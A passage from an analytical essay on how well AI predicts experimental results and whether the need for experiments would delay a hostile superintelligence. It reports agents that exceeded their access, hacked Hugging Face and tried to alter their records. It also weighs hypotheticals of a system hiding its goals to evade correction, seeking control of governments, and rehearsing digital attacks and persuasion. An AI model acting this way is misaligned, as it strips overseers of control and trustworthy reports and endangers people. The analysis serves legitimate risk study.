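The most impressive results come from social science. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in *Nature* in 2026. According to a 2024 draft of the paper, they gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers show people different texts and compare their answers. GPT-4 predicted how people of various backgrounds would respond. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual sizes was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for experiments whose results were not yet published at GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain the success.

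A high correlation means that larger predictions went with larger effects. The correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were double the actual effect. Bansal and colleagues note that the models did overestimate the effects. A campaigner could use such predictions to choose the better of two messages, but not to reliably estimate how many people it would persuade.

Language models also did better than neuroscientists on an earlier test, BrainBench (2024). Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took summaries of published neuroscience studies and made a second version of each with a changed result. The models identified the original 81% of the time on average, and neuroscientists 63%. Wen and colleagues consider this an easy task, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. Researchers also write a summary's opening sentences after they know the result, so those sentences can contain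 hints that a scientist planning the experiment would not have.

The models in BrainBench were more often right when they were more confident, unlike most of those in SciPredict. For BrainBench, Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability the model assigned to each version of the text, whereas for SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence, partly because companies often keep the underlying probabilities private. Some of the poor calibration in SciPredict may therefore come from how models report their confidence, in which case developers might be able to improve calibration without improving the predictions.

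### Cells with altered genes

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict these changes, hoping to replace some laboratory work. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven of these networks with very simple methods.

In one test, the networks had to predict what happens when a biologist switches on two genes together. The simple method added up each gene's separate effects. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and the other raises it by 1, the method predicts a rise of 3. None of the networks predicted the results better than this method did. They therefore failed to find the pairs of genes whose joint effect differs from the sum, which is what a biologist would need them for.

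In the same study, training on large collections of measurements from undisturbed cells improved predictions only slightly, and less than training on the results of earlier genetic changes did. As with the hospital's records, observational data was a poor substitute for data from interventions.

Later in 2025, researchers at Shift Bioscience, a company that develops such networks, replied that the usual measures of error are misleading. Most genes barely respond to most changes, so a method that always predicts the average response looks accurate. They reported that several networks beat that average when the measures were corrected. That would mean the networks had learned something about particular genes, but it wouldn't show that they predict well enough to replace an experiment.

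### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the form of the question. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the drug for rats' tendons helps, but thinks that any improvement between 0 and 10 points is equally likely. The forecaster will always be right about whether the drug helps, but has only a 20% chance of giving the right number if answers from 4 to 6 are accepted. The gap between 82% for the direction of a change in a program and 13% for a number in SciPredict is therefore much smaller than it looks.

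A planner needs the number for some plans but not others. An engineer choosing between two designs may only need to know which is better, but a doctor prescribing a drug needs to know the dose.

The fields also differ in how much of the experiment the description includes. In a survey experiment, the model can read the same text as the participants. In machine learning, it can read the whole program, though usually not all the data. A description of the thin film leaves out most of its defects and small variations in thickness, which may affect how fast it responds to light. Nobody could have calculated the measured response time of 0.0022 seconds from the question alone.

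How well AI predicts results also depends on how many past examples it can learn from. AlphaFold learned from the protein structures in the Protein Data Bank. The internet contains a great many opinions and machine learning results, but few measurements of what happens when a biologist changes two specific genes in a given kind of cell.

### The contrast with mathematics

A mathematician needs no measurements to find out whether a theorem follows from the axioms, because the answer depends only on the axioms. A computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so an AI system can attempt a vast number of proofs during training and learn from each failure.

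AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in predicting experiments. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. AI systems have since solved problems that professional mathematicians had not.

If weak reasoning were the only obstacle to predicting experiments, models that have become much better at proofs should also have become much better at forecasting results. They have not, which supports the view that missing facts are the larger obstacle. Among the models in SciPredict, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Exam scores therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy, though this estimate is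 rough because there were so few models.

But the speed of feedback could also explain much of the contrast. A model in training gets feedback on a failed proof within moments, but is hardly ever trained to predict how rats' tendons heal. Fine-tuning on past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at choosing between methods from 52% to 77%, so similar training might help in biology too. Biologists would first have to collect enough results, but they could take these from past experiments instead of running new ones.

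### From present models to a superintelligence

A superintelligence could presumably predict whatever current models can. Some of these models' failures came from poor use of facts they already knew, so a superintelligence that reasoned better would probably score higher, though nobody knows by how much.

The experts' ratings are some evidence that many of the results could not have been predicted from the descriptions. The experts were right only about 5% of the time on questions where they thought an experiment was essential, and the models also did worse on those questions. But the ratings reflect what humans can work out. Many scientists, for example, would have given protein folding a low rating for predictability before AlphaFold.

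Researchers could measure how much chance limits prediction by repeating experiments. If two runs of the same experiments have a correlation of 0.8, a perfect forecaster could account for only 80% of the variation in a single run, because the rest is chance. Bansal and colleagues propose repeating their own runs for this purpose. If a model scored below that limit, the shortfall could come from poor reasoning, facts missing from the experiment's description, or both. To separate these causes, researchers could add measurements to the description and see whether the predictions improved.

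For a plan that has to work the first time, good calibration could matter as much as high accuracy, because it would let a planner choose predictable steps. Current models mostly can't identify which results are predictable, though the human experts could do so fairly well. But even at the experts' best rate of about 80% per step, a plan with five independent steps would work only about a third of the time.

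## How much experiments would delay a dangerous system

A hostile system that could not trust its predictions would have to test parts of its plan first, which would give people time to notice and stop it. Luuk, who applied Bacon's and Popper's ideas to superintelligence, built a simple model of how long this testing would take.

In his model, a reasoner chooses among untested hypotheses, most of which are useless. With probability b it picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of random picks turn out to be useful. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

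b + (1 − b) × r.

Suppose one random pick in a hundred is useful, so r = 0.01. A reasoner with b = 0.9 has a success rate of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and one with b = 0.1 has a success rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The better reasoner succeeds about 8.3 times as often. If each test takes two weeks, it waits 16 days on average for a success, while the other waits 128 days.

The advantage can never exceed 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, however rare useful hypotheses are. It shrinks as they become more common. If half of all random picks are useful, the better reasoner is only 1.7 times faster.

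Luuk also ran simulations in which a reasoner had to find its way through 100 possible discoveries. It knew ten of them at the start, and there were nine useless hypotheses for every real one. Some discoveries became testable only after others. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital version and 100 units in the physical version. These are the average times to finish:

| Reasoner | Digital tests | Physical tests |
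|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| b = 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| b = 1 (never picks at random) | 9.4 | 902 |

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. Luuk concludes that slow tests set a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can reduce. But the perfect chooser ran about nine tests in both versions, so almost all of the gap comes from his assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one.

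With fast tests, the poor chooser finished in a tenth of the time the perfect chooser took with slow ones. If the model is roughly right, a system that wanted to move quickly would gain more from faster tests than from better guesses.

Converting these units into a delay requires an estimate of how long a real test takes. If a physical test takes two weeks, the reasoner with b = 0.9 finishes in about four and a half months, and the one with b = 0.1 takes more than three years. If a test takes three months, even the reasoner with b = 0.9 needs almost two and a half years.

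### What the model leaves out

The limit of nine depends on the reasoner Luuk chose for comparison, and nobody has measured b for human scientists. Luuk also tried b = 0.009 and b = 0.0009, which raise the limit to 100 and 1,000. Nine may be too low for some fields, because better software seems to have raised the success rate of newly designed protein binders far more than ninefold in three years.

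Whether a hostile plan succeeds depends more on the total time it takes than on how much faster the system is than people. Luuk illustrates this with two simulations in which the reasoner already knows 70% of the discoveries. With no useless hypotheses added, the reasoner with b = 0.9 took 12.2 units and the one with b = 0.1 took 22.0. With three useless hypotheses for every real one, they took 13.1 and 97.8. The better reasoner went from 1.8 times as fast as the other to 7.5 times as fast, but only because the other slowed down. So even a superintelligence that is far faster than human scientists might not be fast enough to surprise them. But a plan that needs only twelve quick tests could be dangerous even if people could carry it out with twenty-two tests.

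Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that every test takes a fixed time, since several of their substitutes for experiments are ways to test faster. Luuk calls this assumption his model's "strongest structural commitment". He defends it by arguing that scientists must also check a new testing method by experiment, at the old speed. This check delays the method's benefit but doesn't remove it. For example, a project that needs nine two-week tests takes 126 days. If the system first spends three two-week tests developing a method that gives answers in a day, the project takes 42 + 9 = 51 days. Luuk accepts that better instruments could speed up testing in this way and that his simulation ignores this.

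He also assumes that each test answers one yes-or-no question. He thinks more informative tests would add little, because the perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But one experiment can sometimes settle several questions, which would reduce the minimum number of tests needed. For example, a biologist can use eleven experiments to find how 1,024 genes affect one another.

In the model, the perfect chooser must also test every hypothesis, although it would already know which ones were useful. Luuk considers such a chooser unrealistic. A real system could still skip the tests and accept the risk. If it were right 90.1% of the time at each of nine independent steps, an untested plan would work about 39% of the time. At 99% per step, the plan would work about 91% of the time. A system that expected people to shut it down soon might accept the lower odds, while one that had time to wait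 would have good reason to test.

### When the experiments are computer runs

Developers might use AI to make a system more capable before it attempted anything dangerous. Experiments in AI research are mostly computer runs, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. But the experiments need computing power, and the largest runs take months.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if AI took over all AI research, and extra research effort kept producing as much progress as recent estimates suggest, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

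However, that calculation leaves out limits on computing and data. It also averages estimates from three fields of AI research, and the uncertainty ranges for two of those fields include values at which progress would gradually slow down instead.

Whether computing would limit progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their computing per researcher when researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a fixed amount of computing, but if σ is below 1, the fixed amount of computing eventually limits research, however much thinking is added.

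Let K be the amount of computing and L the amount of thinking, both starting at 1 and equally important. Two possible values of σ give these formulas for total research effort:

- σ = 2: effort = (½√K + ½√L)²
- σ = ½: effort = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If thinking increases 100-fold and computing stays the same, research effort rises about 30-fold with σ = 2 but only 1.98-fold with σ = ½, where more thinking could never raise it more than 2-fold. Whitfill and Wu show that, with σ = ½, a runaway acceleration would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, even with no extra research effort. They think this is fairly implausible.

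They estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace computing quite easily. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

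The estimates differ because the first counts raw computing, while the second counts experiments nearly as large as a firm's biggest models. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms responded by using far more of it per employee, as they would if they could easily substitute one for the other. The large experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. For example, if the price of computing halves but the biggest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much.

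Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. They lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. In effect, this assumes that the number of full-size experiments a firm could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

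### Evidence from 2026

Both researchers later joined a larger team that calls their results inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. OpenAI's researchers evidently relied heavily on experiments that year, but a much better reasoner might not need as many.

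Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. For that to happen, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, a 1% improvement in the efficiency of AI software leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, so successive improvements get smaller. But they say the 9% figure is very uncertain and has been rising.

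They suggest that AI companies settle the question of computing by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI systems in place of the extra researchers, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of AI research published in October 2026, also leaves the full role of computing to future work and deals only with when AI thinking can replace human thinking.

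A better reasoner might overcome the limit by learning more from small experiments. If researchers could reliably predict how a method would work at full size from a run a thousandth as large, they could do a thousand experiments with the computing power now needed for one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, but that other small runs may reveal little about the largest models.

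Training the largest models can take three months or more. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month run would span as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Developers would have to shorten the runs or keep improving a model they had already trained. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go.

Even if AI research became very fast, a new system would not automatically know how unfamiliar molecules behave. A newsletter from Forethought argues that if AI working inside a data centre invented a way to learn from fewer examples, the method would very likely work on real-world tasks too. If so, the new system would need fewer physical tests, but each test would still take time. Chan and colleagues say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

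### Which catastrophes need new science

How much experiments would delay a hostile system therefore depends on what its plan requires:

| What the plan requires | What the system would have to learn | How experiments could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| New physical technology | How unfamiliar parts behave, separately and together | It may need many rounds of building and testing |
| Existing technology | How to get access to the technology and operate it | It may have to fill gaps in published knowledge |
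| Only digital action and persuasion | How particular computers and people respond | Most feedback comes quickly |

The microscopic machines in *AGI Ruin* are the clearest example of new physical technology. The critic who argues that they would need laboratory work thinks human operators could delay them by years if they wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world. Until the system could replace the people who supply its chips and electricity, it would have a reason to remain useful, even if its long-term goals were harmful. Researchers could use that time to study the system and correct its goals, so their first mistake need not be fatal.

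Experiments could plausibly delay a dangerous system by years, but nobody has calculated the delay, which would depend on how long each round of tests takes. The delay would be less useful if the system hid its goals while it waited, because researchers might see nothing to correct.

Repeated tests would give people more chances to notice a dangerous system. Suppose that each laboratory test independently has a 2% chance of making someone suspicious. A system that needed 88 tests, about as many as the reasoner with b = 0.1 in Luuk's physical simulation, would have a 17% chance of going unnoticed. A system that needed ten, like the reasoner with b = 0.9, would have an 82% chance. Running the tests in parallel would save time but would involve more laboratories and more people.

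Replacing experiments with calculation might not keep the plan secret either. The computational physicist who used the band gap to question *AGI Ruin* points out that secret calculations would slow the system down, which might lead its developers to investigate or to replace it with a faster system.

The main reply to the argument about delay is that many other catastrophes need little or no new science. A system could try to misuse existing weapons or infrastructure. Luuk accepts that if existing knowledge is enough for this, the time needed for new discoveries no longer protects anyone, and the system's main obstacle is getting access to the weapons or infrastructure. He adds that published knowledge may be unreliable or leave out skills that people learn by practice, so the system might still need some tests.

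Experiments would delay digital plans least. A system can try thousands of attacks on its own copy of a program without alerting the owner of the real one. Persuasion is harder to rehearse because there is no copy of the person, but the system can adjust its approach after every reply. But some digital tests are slow, and failed attempts on a well-defended network can alert its owners.

A digital attack can require very little new science, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. All of this used existing computers and software. Breaking into one company is far from a global catastrophe, and investigators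 worked out what had happened.

A system that wanted to survive could not use existing technology to kill everyone, because it would still need people to keep it running. It might instead try to control governments and companies while people kept working for it, which would require persuasion and money but perhaps no new physical technology.

Slow physical work can also delay the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues expect that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity can move at similar speeds, since both mostly work with software. They point out that a biological virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A defender may therefore have to wait longer than an attacker, even if both have equally capable AI.

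A hostile system could also combine these routes by first using digital action and persuasion to gain money and influence, then paying laboratories to develop the new technology it needed. The experiments would take just as long, but people might no longer be able to stop them.
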